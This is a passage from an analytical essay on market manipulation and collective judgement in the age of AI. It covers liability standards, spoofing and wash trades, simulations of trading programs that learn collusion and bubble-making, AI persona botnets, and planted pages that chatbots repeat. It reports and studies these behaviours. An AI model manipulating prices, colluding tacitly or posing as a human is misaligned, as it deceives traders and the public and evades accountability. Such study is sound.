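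### Four possible substitutes

Investigators could look at what the operator intended, whether deploying the system was reckless, what the system was trained to maximise, or what effect it had. The table applies each of these standards to five invented versions of the benchmark trade and shows whether the firm would be responsible.

| What happened at the firm | Operator's intent | Recklessness | Training objective | Effect |
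|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers wanted the benchmark moved and trained the system to do it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managers saw the behaviour in tests and deployed the system anyway | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managers never tested for it | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Managers tested carefully, but the behaviour appeared later | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An employee's typing error placed the same orders | No | No | No | Yes |

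Judging manipulation by the operator's intent is closest to what most people mean by the word, and it protects firms from punishment for accidents. But it also gives firms a reason not to find out what their systems do. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) identifies proving intent as a key difficulty for regulators when algorithms develop manipulative strategies by themselves. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes a similar problem with the US ban on spoofing, an offence defined as placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can trade against them.

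A recklessness standard gives firms less reason to stay ignorant of what their algorithms might do. Recklessness also becomes easier to prove as evidence of the risk accumulates. Before anyone had shown that a profit-seeking algorithm could learn to move a benchmark, a firm could reasonably say it had not considered the possibility. A firm that now gives such an algorithm a large contract tied to a benchmark without testing it has a weaker excuse, though a court might still find the firm careless rather than reckless.

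The training objective is the most useful of the four for working out what kind of event occurred. An investigator with access to the benchmark algorithm could retrain it without the contract. Buying 10,000 shares at $33 would then lose $10,000, so a system trained for profit should learn not to do it. If the retrained algorithm stops making the purchases, their function was to move the benchmark, whether or not any person wanted that.

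Google's crawler would have misread the old article's date whatever happened to United's share price, so its mistake was distortion without manipulation. The benchmark algorithm, by contrast, produced a false signal because doing so was profitable.

But an objective is a poor basis for blame. Almost every trading firm trains its systems to make money, and the careful firm in the fourth row was as innocent in doing so as any other. With language models, even the developer may not know exactly which habits the training rewarded.

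Liability by effect avoids these questions and gives firms the strongest reason to prevent harm. The EU already takes this approach in part. Article 12(1)(a) of the Market Abuse Regulation covers trades that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about price, supply or demand, and leaves the trader to show a legitimate reason for them. However, *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* questions whether the European rules credibly deter AI misconduct, because opaque, self-learning systems make it hard to detect abuse and attribute it to anyone. A strict effects standard would also treat a typing error like deliberate manipulation, so it suits compensation and modest fines better than prison sentences.

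Legal standards between recklessness and strict liability already exist. *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav 2016) considered negligence among the options for automated trading, and the SEC can already bring some cases about the offer or sale of securities without proving scienter. Senator Mark Warner's 2023 bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, would have removed the scienter requirement for people who deploy AI, unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. Rauterberg points out that this amounts to a negligence standard. Under that standard, the firm in the table that never tested would be liable and the firm that tested carefully would not, which seems the right line for civil penalties.

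The bill did not become law. Warner and Senator John Kennedy introduced a new version on August 6, 2026, and it went to the banking committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026). PRIA's summary, *FAIRR Act*, describes a clause under which using AI would not let firms break or avoid securities law. That clause alone would not settle whether prosecutors must still prove scienter. The bill would also give the SEC 180 days to write rules requiring firms to test and monitor their AI systems under human oversight. The resulting records would help under any of the four standards, because they would show what a system did in testing, who knew about it and what the firm changed before letting it trade.

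## Checking whether trades and voices are what they seem

The benchmark algorithm bought shares at $33 without making any statements, and the record of its purchases was accurate. But traders take a purchase as a sign that someone thinks the shares are worth the price, just as readers take a hundred posts for the views of a hundred people. Either inference can be wrong even if everything written is true.

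### Fake trades and fake orders

The simplest way to fake demand is to trade with oneself. Suppose an owner of battery shares sells 5,000 of them from one account to another at $32.50, then back at $33, then across again at $33.50. Other traders see 15,000 shares change hands at rising prices, but the owner still has the same shares and cash, minus fees.

Section 9(a)(1) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans these wash trades when their purpose is to create a misleading appearance of activity. It also bans matched trades, which two people arrange in advance for the same purpose. Fox and colleagues consider both bans relatively uncontroversial, because a trade that leaves ownership unchanged does nothing useful.

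Spoofing works through orders that never become trades. For example, a trader who wants to sell 5,000 shares for more than the current price of $32 enters orders to buy 100,000 shares just below $32. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their own bids to $32.30. The spoofer sells to them, makes $1,500 more than they would have at $32, and cancels the buy orders.

Those orders were real while they stood, since anyone could have sold to the spoofer, and honest traders also cancel orders all day as prices change. So the offence depends on what the trader planned when placing them. That plan is hard to infer from a single cancellation, but much easier to infer from a thousand large orders that were all cancelled just after a small sale in the other direction. A trading program leaves that kind of record.

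### Real trades made to move a price

Open-market manipulation is harder to identify because the trades are genuine. The buyer risks real money and ends up owning real shares.

In the best-known American case, the financiers Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn held about 6.7 million shares in Gulf & Western. Its chairman agreed to buy them back, but only at the market price, then $44.75. Boesky told the trader John Mulheren that it would be great if the stock traded at $45. The next morning Mulheren's firm ordered 75,000 shares, more than twice as many as had traded so far that day, and the price reached $45. Within ten minutes Boesky and Icahn called the chairman to sell. The extra 25 cents a share brought them almost $1.7 million. The stock closed at $43.63, and Mulheren lost $64,406.

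Fox and colleagues call this open-market manipulation with an external interest, meaning someone gains from the price without having to resell the shares. The benchmark algorithm's contract was also an external interest. Without an external interest, a manipulator has to profit from the trades themselves, which is much harder.

### Whether such trades pay, and whether anyone can define them

Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991) that the law should abandon the concept of manipulation. Part of their case was that people who try to manipulate prices by trading lose money and eventually stop. Suppose a manipulator buys 10,000 shares in a battery company and pushes the price steadily from $32 to $34, paying $33 on average. Selling the shares pushes the price steadily back down to $32, so they also sell for $33 on average.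 After trading costs, the manipulator has lost money.

They also argued that nothing observable separates a manipulative trade from an honest one. An investor who buys shares because they look cheap and sells after the price rises leaves the same record as a manipulator. Only their purposes differ, and a court has to guess what those were. Honest investors who fear a wrong guess may trade less, and prices would then reflect less of what they know.

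Fox and colleagues reply that the price need not fall as far as it rose. If the manipulator's sales push it only from $34 to $33, the average sale brings $33.50 and the scheme makes $5,000 before costs. They describe three situations in which a trader might expect this:

- Just before a company reports its earnings, other traders suspect that any large order comes from an insider, so prices react strongly. After the report they react less.
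- Many investors may have left standing orders to buy if the price passes a certain level, usually to limit losses on a bet against the stock. The manipulator's purchases set these off, and they push the price up further.
- There may be few offers to sell near the current price but plenty of bids to buy, so that buying moves the price more than selling does.

A manipulator usually has to probe the market with small orders to find the second or third situation, and those orders leave evidence. Fox and colleagues cite research by Adam Clark-Joseph on eight high-speed traders in stock index futures who regularly lost money on small orders and sometimes made a lot on large ones. In the earnings case, they concede that an outsider could not tell the manipulator from a diligent investor without something like an incriminating email.

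Fischel and Ross were partly right. Manipulation for trading profit alone is probably uncommon, and some of it is indistinguishable from research. Their argument is much weaker when a trader has an outside interest in the price, because the trader can lose money on every share and still gain far more elsewhere. Timing can also help identify these cases, since few people have an innocent reason to buy heavily just before a price settles their own side contract.

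Nobody knows how often this happens. One study that Fox and colleagues discuss found only eight complaints about manipulated closing prices on four North American exchanges between 1999 and 2005. Using a statistical model, the study nevertheless estimated that about 1% of closing prices had been manipulated, a projection that Fox and colleagues call perhaps speculative.

### What American and European law ask

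Section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act covers genuine trades. It bans a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security or moves its price, if the purpose is to induce other people to buy or sell. Almost any large investor's ordinary trading has one of these effects, so whether it is illegal depends on its purpose. Courts have seldom explained what "purpose" means, partly because until 2010 the section applied only to securities traded on exchanges, while the easiest stocks to manipulate traded elsewhere.

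Most cases have instead relied on Section 10(b), the source of Rule 10b-5, which bans any "manipulative or deceptive device". American appeals courts disagree about whether trading alone can be such a device. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), the Third Circuit required the trader to have injected inaccurate information into the market. It did not think lawful sales did this, even if the trader meant to lower the price. The D.C. Circuit decided in *Markowski v. SEC* (2001) that an improper purpose could be enough. The Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement in 2016.

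The Second Circuit, which covers New York and so hears many of the most important financial cases, has moved towards the D.C. Circuit's view. In 1991 it overturned Mulheren's conviction because the evidence didn't show that he had bought the shares for Boesky's sake, and added that it had "misgivings" about treating such trades as a crime at all. But in *United States v. Phillips* (2025), it upheld a conviction based only on open-market trades.

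Neil Phillips, a British hedge fund manager, had paid about $2 million for an option on the South African rand. It would pay $20 million if, at any moment before January 2, 2018, a dollar bought fewer than 12.50 rand. On December 18 the rate fell to 12.52 before rising again. In the early hours of December 26, when American and European markets were closed and few people were trading, Phillips told a banker in Singapore that his aim was to "trade thru" 12.50. He sold $725 million for rand in under an hour and told the banker to stop when the rate reached 12.499.

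The jury had to decide whether Phillips meant to send a "false pricing signal". The trial judge told jurors that a trade with two purposes was not manipulative if the trader would have made it at the same time and in the same way for the legitimate purpose alone. Phillips said he also wanted to profit if the rand kept rising. But he had asked the banker to accept whatever price buyers offered, which is unusual for someone building an investment. The appeals court rejected his argument that deception had to be his only purpose.

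By December 28 the rate had fallen to about 12.27, so the option might well have paid out without his help. The earlier trades were still dishonest, just as the battery maker's use of fake customers would be even if its contract were real.

*Phillips* does not end the disagreement between the courts, because prosecutors brought it under commodities law. The Supreme Court has since turned down Phillips's appeal, but his main argument there was that the United States had no jurisdiction, according to The Full FX's *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*. The conviction of Bill Hwang, whose fund Archegos collapsed in 2021, is also an imperfect test. A jury found him guilty of ten counts, including six of market manipulation (Newsday, 2024), and Morrison Foerster (2024) had argued before the verdict that the prosecution's theory was hard to reconcile with *Mulheren*. But prosecutors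 also accused Hwang of lying to banks about the size of his positions, as Godoy reported for Reuters, so the case did not rest on trading alone.

Article 12(1)(a) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades and orders that send false or misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level. A trader who claims legitimate reasons must also have followed a market practice the regulator accepts. A European regulator could therefore start with what a trading program's orders led other people to believe, without first proving why its owner wanted the price to move.

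### When the victim is a program

Manipulation can also mislead software. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts on Mango Markets, an automated cryptocurrency platform that lent money against the market value of a customer's holdings. In one account he bet that the platform's token, MNGO, would rise, and in the other that it would fall. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges. The price jumped, the first account showed a large gain, and the platform lent him money against it. When he sold the tokens the price fell, and he borrowed against the second account too. He took more than $100 million in all, nearly everything the platform held.

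A jury convicted Eisenberg, but in May 2025 the trial judge overturned all three convictions, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). The judge agreed that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO but found that prosecutors had not shown that the crime took place in New York. The fraud charge failed because Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything to the platform by borrowing, since it had no rule against manipulation and did not require borrowers to repay.

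An investigator should therefore check more than whether anyone lied to the lending program. Eisenberg's false signal was on the other exchanges, where people and programs mistook his purchases for ordinary demand.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Eisenberg and Phillips planned their trades, but Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked whether trading programs could collude without a plan, an agreement or any communication. Their paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, is the source of the price-fixing simulations mentioned earlier.

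Their simulated market contains people who trade at random, a market maker who sets prices, long-term investors who pay little attention to news, and a few speculators, played by programs, who receive information about the asset's value. Each program keeps a table that scores every action in every situation by expected profit. It usually picks the action with the best score, but sometimes tries another at random, and adjusts the score after each result. It makes fewer random choices over time. Goldstein explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the researchers then compared the programs' profits with two benchmarks, full competition and a perfect cartel.

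An invented example shows the potential gain. Two programs both learn that a $32 share is worth $33.80. The price rises by 10 cents for every 1,000 shares they buy in total, and both pay the final price.

| What the programs buy | Final price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 6,000 shares | $33.20 | $3,600 |
| Both buy 4,500 shares | $32.90 | $4,050 |
| One buys 6,000, the other 4,500 | $33.05 | $4,500 and $3,375 |

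Both buyers do better if they both hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more while the other holds back. When both hold back, the price also stays 90 cents below the true value instead of 60, so everyone else learns less from it.

When there was little random trading, the programs sustained this restraint through what economists call a price trigger. If the price moved further than restrained buying could explain, the other programs began trading aggressively, and all the programs' profits fell. The programs learned that abandoning restraint wasn't worth it. In the example, a program that does so gains $450 once and then loses $450 in every round of competition that follows.

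Random trading hides who bought what, so a trigger can't work in a very noisy market. The programs still made collusive profits there, through what Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". An aggressive trade based on good information sometimes loses money through bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate of that action, experiments less over time, and may never learn that the action was sound. If every program makes the same mistake, they all trade cautiously. With moderate noise, neither mechanism worked well, and profits stayed closer to the competitive level.

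Both routes made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. But every purchase reflected a real estimate that the shares were underpriced, so no program sent a false signal and an investigator would find no fake trades. This looks more like distortion without manipulation, although competition authorities might still object.

### Programs that learn to lead others on

In a second set of simulations, the programs could plan, meaning they could anticipate how a trade today would change the market tomorrow. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a market that also includes trend-followers, who buy because a price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited money.

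Suppose good news raises the true value of a battery share from $32 to $34. The planning programs buy together and push the price above $34. Trend-followers see it rising and buy too, which raises it to $37. The programs sell to them as the price falls, and it settles at $34. The programs profit at the expense of the people who bought at $36 or $37.

When the programs buy, trend-followers buy too and push the price up further. Their buying then absorbs the programs' sales. As a result, the price rises more when the programs buy than it falls when they sell, which Fischel and Ross thought a manipulator could not count on.

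Coordination is harder here than in the first study. Once the price is far too high, each program has an incentive to sell before the others do. If one program breaks from the plan early, there is no bubble yet, so the others have little way to punish it. The programs solved both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles (or crashes, which work the same way in reverse) and made prices more volatile.

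All of these results come from simulations. Goldstein argues that the simulations are more credible than laboratory experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how a program behaves. That is a fair point about the programs, but the simulated market may still differ from a real one. Real trend-followers may learn from their losses, real arbitrageurs may have more capital, and firms may change a program long before it settles on a strategy. Goldstein also notes that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet look for the pattern in real prices.

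If an investigator found such a program in a real market, they could retrain it, as with the benchmark algorithm, but in a simulated market with no trend-followers. If the retrained program still bought the shares at $35, the original was probably wrong about their value. If it stopped at $34, the original had been buying above that price to draw other people in.

### How long a wealthy trader can hold a price

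Prediction markets are tempting targets for manipulation because many people read their prices as probabilities. Older markets were hard to manipulate because they limited each person's stake. PredictIt's limit, for example, was $3,500 per market. Newer markets allow far larger stakes. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Polymarket that Donald Trump would win the US presidential election, and the odds moved towards Trump for a time.

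Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated such a trader, known as a whale, in an election market with 100 other bettors. Those bettors received noisy information about the true odds and updated their beliefs at each step. The whale never changed its mind. In the researchers' simplified mathematical version, the price settles at an error of

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's own error.

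If the true chance is 50% and a whale with 40% of the money bets as though it were 60%, the price settles at 54%. In the simulations, too, the whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause what the researchers considered meaningful error. But someone who wants to shift the odds has no reason to exaggerate only modestly. By the same formula, a whale with 20% of the money that bets as though victory were certain moves the price to 60%, although the formula is an approximation and may not hold for so extreme a bettor.

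Well-informed bettors earned more when a whale was present, which gives them a reason to correct the price. The correction took longer when bettors were slow to change their minds. Moderate copying of the market price had little effect on how fast it recovered, but when all bettors relied entirely on the market price, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

Field evidence on how long manipulation distorts prices is mixed. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate election betting markets over more than a century, and planted trades of their own in the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet with play money. The effects had partly faded after 60 days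 but were still detectable. Markets with more traders, more activity and an outside source of probabilities were harder to move.

The difference makes sense because a presidential election attracts thousands of people eager to profit by betting against a manipulator, while an obscure question may attract nobody. Currency traders reversed much of Phillips's effect within hours, when the rate rebounded to 12.545. But a short distortion is enough if a contract pays out at that moment, or if a journalist writes down the odds. Ibrahim and Zaki found that news articles cite Polymarket more often after a jump, so a price can recover while the story about it stays online.

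A huge bet does not prove manipulation either. The French trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had commissioned private polls and only wanted to make money. Trump went on to win. If the trader's account is true, his $45 million brought information into the market, as a large bet is supposed to do.

### Ten voices from one source

A crowd of voices can mislead in the same way as a crowd of trades. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then hears it from a source that is right 80% of the time. The odds are now 4 to 1, so belief rises from 50% to 80%. A second source of the same quality, reaching the same conclusion independently, multiplies the odds by four again, which makes 16 to 1, or about 94%. After ten independent sources:

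odds = 4¹⁰ ≈ 1,050,000 to 1

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before ten sources, each right 80% of the time, all report that it is true. If the sources are independent, the chance that the claim is false falls to about one in a million. But if nine of them only copied the first, they added no evidence, and the chance is still one in five. Someone who mistakes the copies for independent sources will be far too confident.

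Five copies are enough to pass 99.9%, so a campaign doesn't need thousands of accounts to mislead a person who counts each one as independent. It can mislead people even with a true claim, by making it seem that more people reached that claim on their own than really did.

### What AI personas and planted pages have done so far

AI makes copies harder to spot because it can word each one differently and give each account its own history. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts and promote dubious websites, including cryptocurrency ones. They found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted the chatbot's refusals, so a more careful operator would have escaped that search. In 2025, moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that researchers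 at the University of Zurich had secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. Some comments claimed personal experience that no AI model has, such as working as a trauma counsellor.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, join communities, watch how people respond and adjust their messages with little human supervision. Such a swarm could make a fringe view look like a consensus. This is a forecast based on what the components can already do. The Twitter network shows that people will run fake accounts with AI, and the Reddit case shows that AI personas can pass unnoticed for months, but neither shows that a swarm has changed public opinion in a country.

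Other campaigns may target the AI systems that people consult. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year but attracts few human readers, so researchers suspect the articles are meant for chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. In a study of four chatbots published that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered.

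The gap is probably due largely to the questions, since NewsGuard built its tests around false claims that the network was known to spread. Both studies document chatbots repeating planted material, but neither measured whether users believed it, and chatbots have changed since. Investigators again risk mistaking one source for several. Three chatbots that agree because they all found the same planted page count as one source, but a person who consults all three may feel unusually well informed.

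### Where the comparison with wash trades fails

A network of fake accounts can be compared to a wash trade. The comparison fits the battery maker's fake customers, because one person was behind hundreds of apparent buyers. But it can also badly mislead an investigator, because real people often share a view and often express it in the same words.

Suppose a campaign group writes a letter against a new road, and 1,000 residents read it, agree with it, sign it and send it to the council. The letters all make the same argument, so they are weak evidence that the road is a bad idea, but they are good evidence that 1,000 people oppose it. If one person had sent them all from invented addresses, they would be evidence of neither. Identical wording doesn't show whether the senders are real. AI makes wording even less reliable as a guide, because people who ask the same model to polish their letters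 may end up sounding alike.

Investigators need to find out who controls the accounts behind trades and posts. A stock exchange can usually trace both sides of a wash trade to one owner, but most social networks let people post without proving who they are. On those networks, investigators have to rely on indirect signs, such as accounts that one person paid for, that opened on the same day, or that all switch to the same new opinion within an hour. These signs can mislead, because supporters of a real cause also organise, share scripts and post at agreed times.

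A post can also contain useful information, which a wash trade never does. An investor who discovers that the battery maker's customers were fake should stop counting them but still read any company filing they linked to.

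## Checking whether the group's judgement became more accurate

Checks on the message, the source and the voices don't measure whether a group's judgement became more accurate. A crowd of real people who all say what they honestly believe can still be wrong, and a network of fake accounts can happen to push a crowd towards the truth. An investigator can therefore also check whether AI moved the group's estimate closer to what turned out to be true.

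This outcome test can be applied without evidence about anyone's motives, which is useful when a program may not have any. Two economists went further by including outcomes in their definition of manipulation.

### Two ways to damage a market

Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, proposed that a trading strategy should count as illegal price manipulation only if the trader intends a scheme that makes both prices less accurate and the market less liquid.

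They require both harms, less accurate prices and lower liquidity, because ordinary trading often does one of them. An investor who buys battery shares after finding the note about the carmaker's factory makes the price more accurate. But the dealers who sold to that investor lose money and protect themselves by quoting everyone worse prices, which reduces liquidity. A pension fund that sells shares to pay pensions may push the price away from its true value, but dealers can trade with it safely. A rule against either harm alone would catch one of these innocent traders, whereas a strategy that does both has little to justify it.

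Falsely praising an asset and then quickly selling it meets the standard. In slides for a 2009 talk, Kyle and Viswanathan explain that false statements distort the price, and also make the market less liquid because traders can no longer trust what they read. But they don't define manipulation as deceit, because OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, moves prices openly, and they consider it a benign bluff when an informed buyer mixes in a few sales to hide a plan.

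Fox and colleagues object that the definition is too narrow because it leaves out strategies that slightly improve one of the two qualities but badly damage the other. Fox, Glosten and Guan (2024) later analysed such a practice in *Manipulating Citadel*. Most small investors' orders in the US go to trading firms that fill them at slightly better prices than the best on any exchange. Suppose the cheapest battery shares on an exchange cost $32.10 and such a firm charges $32.09. A trader who wants to buy 5,000 shares first offers to sell 100 on an exchange at $32.04. That is now the cheapest offer, so the firm charges $32.03 a share and the trader saves $300.

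Fox, Glosten and Guan conclude that if everyone were free to do this, prices would probably become slightly more accurate, but the damage to liquidity would matter more. They want courts to treat the practice as manipulation, which the two-harm standard would not allow. Kyle and Viswanathan have a partial answer, since their slides list some fake quotes as illegal on grounds other than manipulation.

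Pirrong defines manipulation as intentional conduct that drives prices away from their competitive level. This definition is simpler, but it covers only price effects, so it leaves out conduct that harms liquidity while prices stay accurate.

All of these economists' definitions of manipulation still require intent. The trading programs that learned in simulations to hold back made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so they fall outside Kyle and Viswanathan's definition only because it requires intent. The slides also describe a chief executive who talks up a company without saying anything provably false and uses its expensive shares to buy other firms before the price falls. If the executive was sincerely over-optimistic, an honest mistake caused the same damage. Kyle and Viswanathan concede that such cases are hard to prosecute.

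### How a crowd can be wiser than its members

Polls and votes have no liquidity to damage, so the outcome test for them measures only accuracy. The classic account of when a vote is accurate is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties).

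Suppose 1,001 people vote independently, each with a 52% chance of being right. On average, about 520 will be right, and a majority needs 501. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 16, so it falls below 501 only about one time in ten. The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time, although each person is right only 52% of the time.

Now 200 of them start following the same AI assistant, which is right 70% of the time. The average person's accuracy rises from 52% to nearly 56%, but the majority is now right only about 70% of the time. When the assistant is right, its 200 followers and about 417 of the other 801 people vote correctly, which makes a clear majority. When it is wrong, only about 417 people vote correctly, which is too few for a majority.

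The table shows how the result depends on the number of followers.

| People following the assistant | Majority right when the assistant is right | Majority right when the assistant is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 90% |
| 20 | 97% | 73% | 90% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 35% | 80% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 2% | 70% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 70% |

If more than about 38 people, less than 4% of the group, follow the assistant, the others will probably lose the vote whenever it makes a mistake. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, credits Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann with identifying this kind of threshold. The threshold is higher when people's own judgement is more accurate. If each person were right 60% of the time, the group could tolerate about 17% of its members copying one source.

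To judge an assistant's effect on a group, it is better to compare its accuracy with that of the majority the group would have formed without it than with that of individual users. In this vote, an assistant that is right 70% of the time makes every user more accurate but makes the group's decision less accurate. One that is right 95% of the time would have improved the decision, however many people followed it.

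### How many independent people a crowd is worth

Usually nobody knows exactly who followed whom, but researchers can measure how strongly people's errors go together. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined vote is only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, which most people would consider a weak correlation, a million people count as about 20 independent people. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that this number can never exceed 1/ρ, however large the group. Karge's results show that if everyone copies the same leader with some probability, and the leader is no more accurate than they are, the correlation equals that probability squared. People therefore need to copy the leader only about 22% of the time to produce a correlation of 0.05.

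The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, so it doesn't give the majority's accuracy directly. According to *Odds Law*, if shared influences never make the average member more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as the group grows, only more slowly. If they sometimes do, some errors will remain at any group size. The second case applies to the 1,001 voters, because only 42% of them vote correctly when the assistant is wrong. With a million voters in the same proportions, the majority would still be wrong 30% of the time.

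AI systems asked separately can also make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of language models that graded other models' answers. Nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that of independent judges would have been. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes did not help, because the votes lacked the necessary information.

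Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, found an even stronger correlation between the daily stock calls of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed companies from February to November 2026. When all three models gave a call on the same stock, all three calls were to buy 97.0% of the time in a calm market and 95.6% of the time after a market fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority call was right 59.9% of the time, whereas the majority call of three independent models with the same accuracy would be right 64.9% of the time.

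Part of that correlation is almost automatic, because three analysts who always say "buy" will all be right when a share rises and all be wrong when it falls, whether or not they reason alike. The sample is also small and consists mostly of technology companies.

### Thinking alone or thinking together

The jury theorem seems to imply that people should keep their opinions to themselves until they have voted. But people also learn from each other, and someone who never listens to anyone may judge independently but know too little to judge well. Epistemic democrats, who defend democracy by the quality of its decisions, disagree about how to balance independence with learning from others.

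Whether discussion makes a group more accurate depends partly on the group's size. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time, and discussion would lead them all to a shared view that is right 75% of the time. If three people voted without talking, the majority would be right 64.8% of the time, so discussion would help. With 101 people, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, so the same discussion would lower their accuracy by 23 percentage points. But the 98% figure assumes that their errors are independent, which is rarely true of a hundred people who live in the same country and read the same news.

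Goodin and Spiekermann's *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018) uses the jury theorem to defend large electorates, while treating shared influences as a serious danger. Hélène Landemore puts more weight on deliberation. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that including many people brings in different ways of thinking about a problem, and that discussion lets the group use them.

David Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) that people who defer to opinion leaders can, under some conditions, become more accurate without losing their independence. In the simplest case, everyone has a different adviser. If the 200 followers had each used a different assistant, each right 70% of the time and with errors independent of the others', the majority would have been right 99.98% of the time, so the damage came from sharing one assistant.

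Estlund did not think the theorem could justify democracy, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he accepts that some people judge better than others but rejects rule by the competent, because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are. The same doubt applies to a proposal that everyone defer to the most accurate AI, because its record covers past questions and the next one may be of a kind it gets wrong.

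Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann identified a deeper problem with the theorem. Its two main assumptions, that voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, are hard to justify together. Secret ballots stop people from copying each other's votes, but their errors can still be linked because they have read the same reports and learned the same concepts. To treat the errors as independent, a theorist has to hold those shared causes fixed, for example by looking only at cases in which everyone has read the same forged report. In those cases people are more likely to be wrong than right, so the assumption of competence fails.

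Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced the theorem with one in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The evidence that a crowd's members share limits how accurate the crowd can be. If that evidence points the right way in 90% of cases and misleads people in the rest, the majority's accuracy can approach 90% but never pass it, however many people vote. Better education can raise that limit, and so can discussion that brings out new evidence, which is why they say their theorem restores the importance of both.

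Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and on many expert panels. AI summaries could make it more common elsewhere. A thousand investors who each read a company's 200-page report will overlook different things, but if they all read the same AI summary instead, they will all miss whatever it left out.

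Elizabeth Anderson's *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) criticises the jury theorem for leaving out what happens after the vote. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Anderson treats a policy as an experiment, so people can learn from its results that they were wrong. This works only if the people who disagreed with the policy, or who are affected by it, can make themselves heard through elections, protests and a free press. Anderson gives the example of community forestry in South Asia, where men made the rules without the women who gathered firewood and knew things about the forest that the men did not.

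Correcting mistakes can matter more than being right the first time. A group that is initially right 70% of the time but later corrects four-fifths of its mistakes ends up right 94% of the time, compared with 90% for a group that starts at 90% and never reconsiders.

The majority's accuracy can hide a loss of dissent. The vote is right about 70% of the time whether 200 people follow the assistant or all 1,001 do. But with 200 followers, about 417 people still give the correct answer when the assistant is wrong, and they may persuade the rest to look again, whereas nobody disagrees if everyone follows the assistant. An investigator should therefore check whether dissent survived as well as whether the majority was right.

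### When AI learns from beliefs it helped to form

The 1,001 voters used an assistant whose accuracy stayed the same. In the two-way learning that Acemoglu and colleagues model, the AI changes too. At each step, people's new beliefs are a blend of what the people around them think and what the AI last told them. The AI then revises its answer:

new answer = k × previous answer + (1 − k) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

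The number k is between 0 and 1. When k is low, the AI updates fast and mostly repeats what people believe now. The weights in the average describe whose beliefs the training data represents.

An invented example shows why speed matters. Two-thirds of the population belong to a group whose estimates average 110, and the other third belong to a group whose estimates average 80. Everyone's information is equally good, so the best shared estimate is the average across all people, 100. People listen mostly to their own group. The larger group gets 60% of the weight in the AI's training. Its members rely on the AI for 90% of each new belief, and members of the smaller group rely on it for 10%.

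The table shows where everyone eventually settles, according to the paper's formula. The fast AI keeps 10% of its previous answer at each step, and the slow one keeps 99%.

| How much people stick to their own group | No AI | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links within a group are 5 times as likely as links between groups | 102.8 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Links within a group are 45 times as likely | 103.8 | 89.8 | 97.6 |

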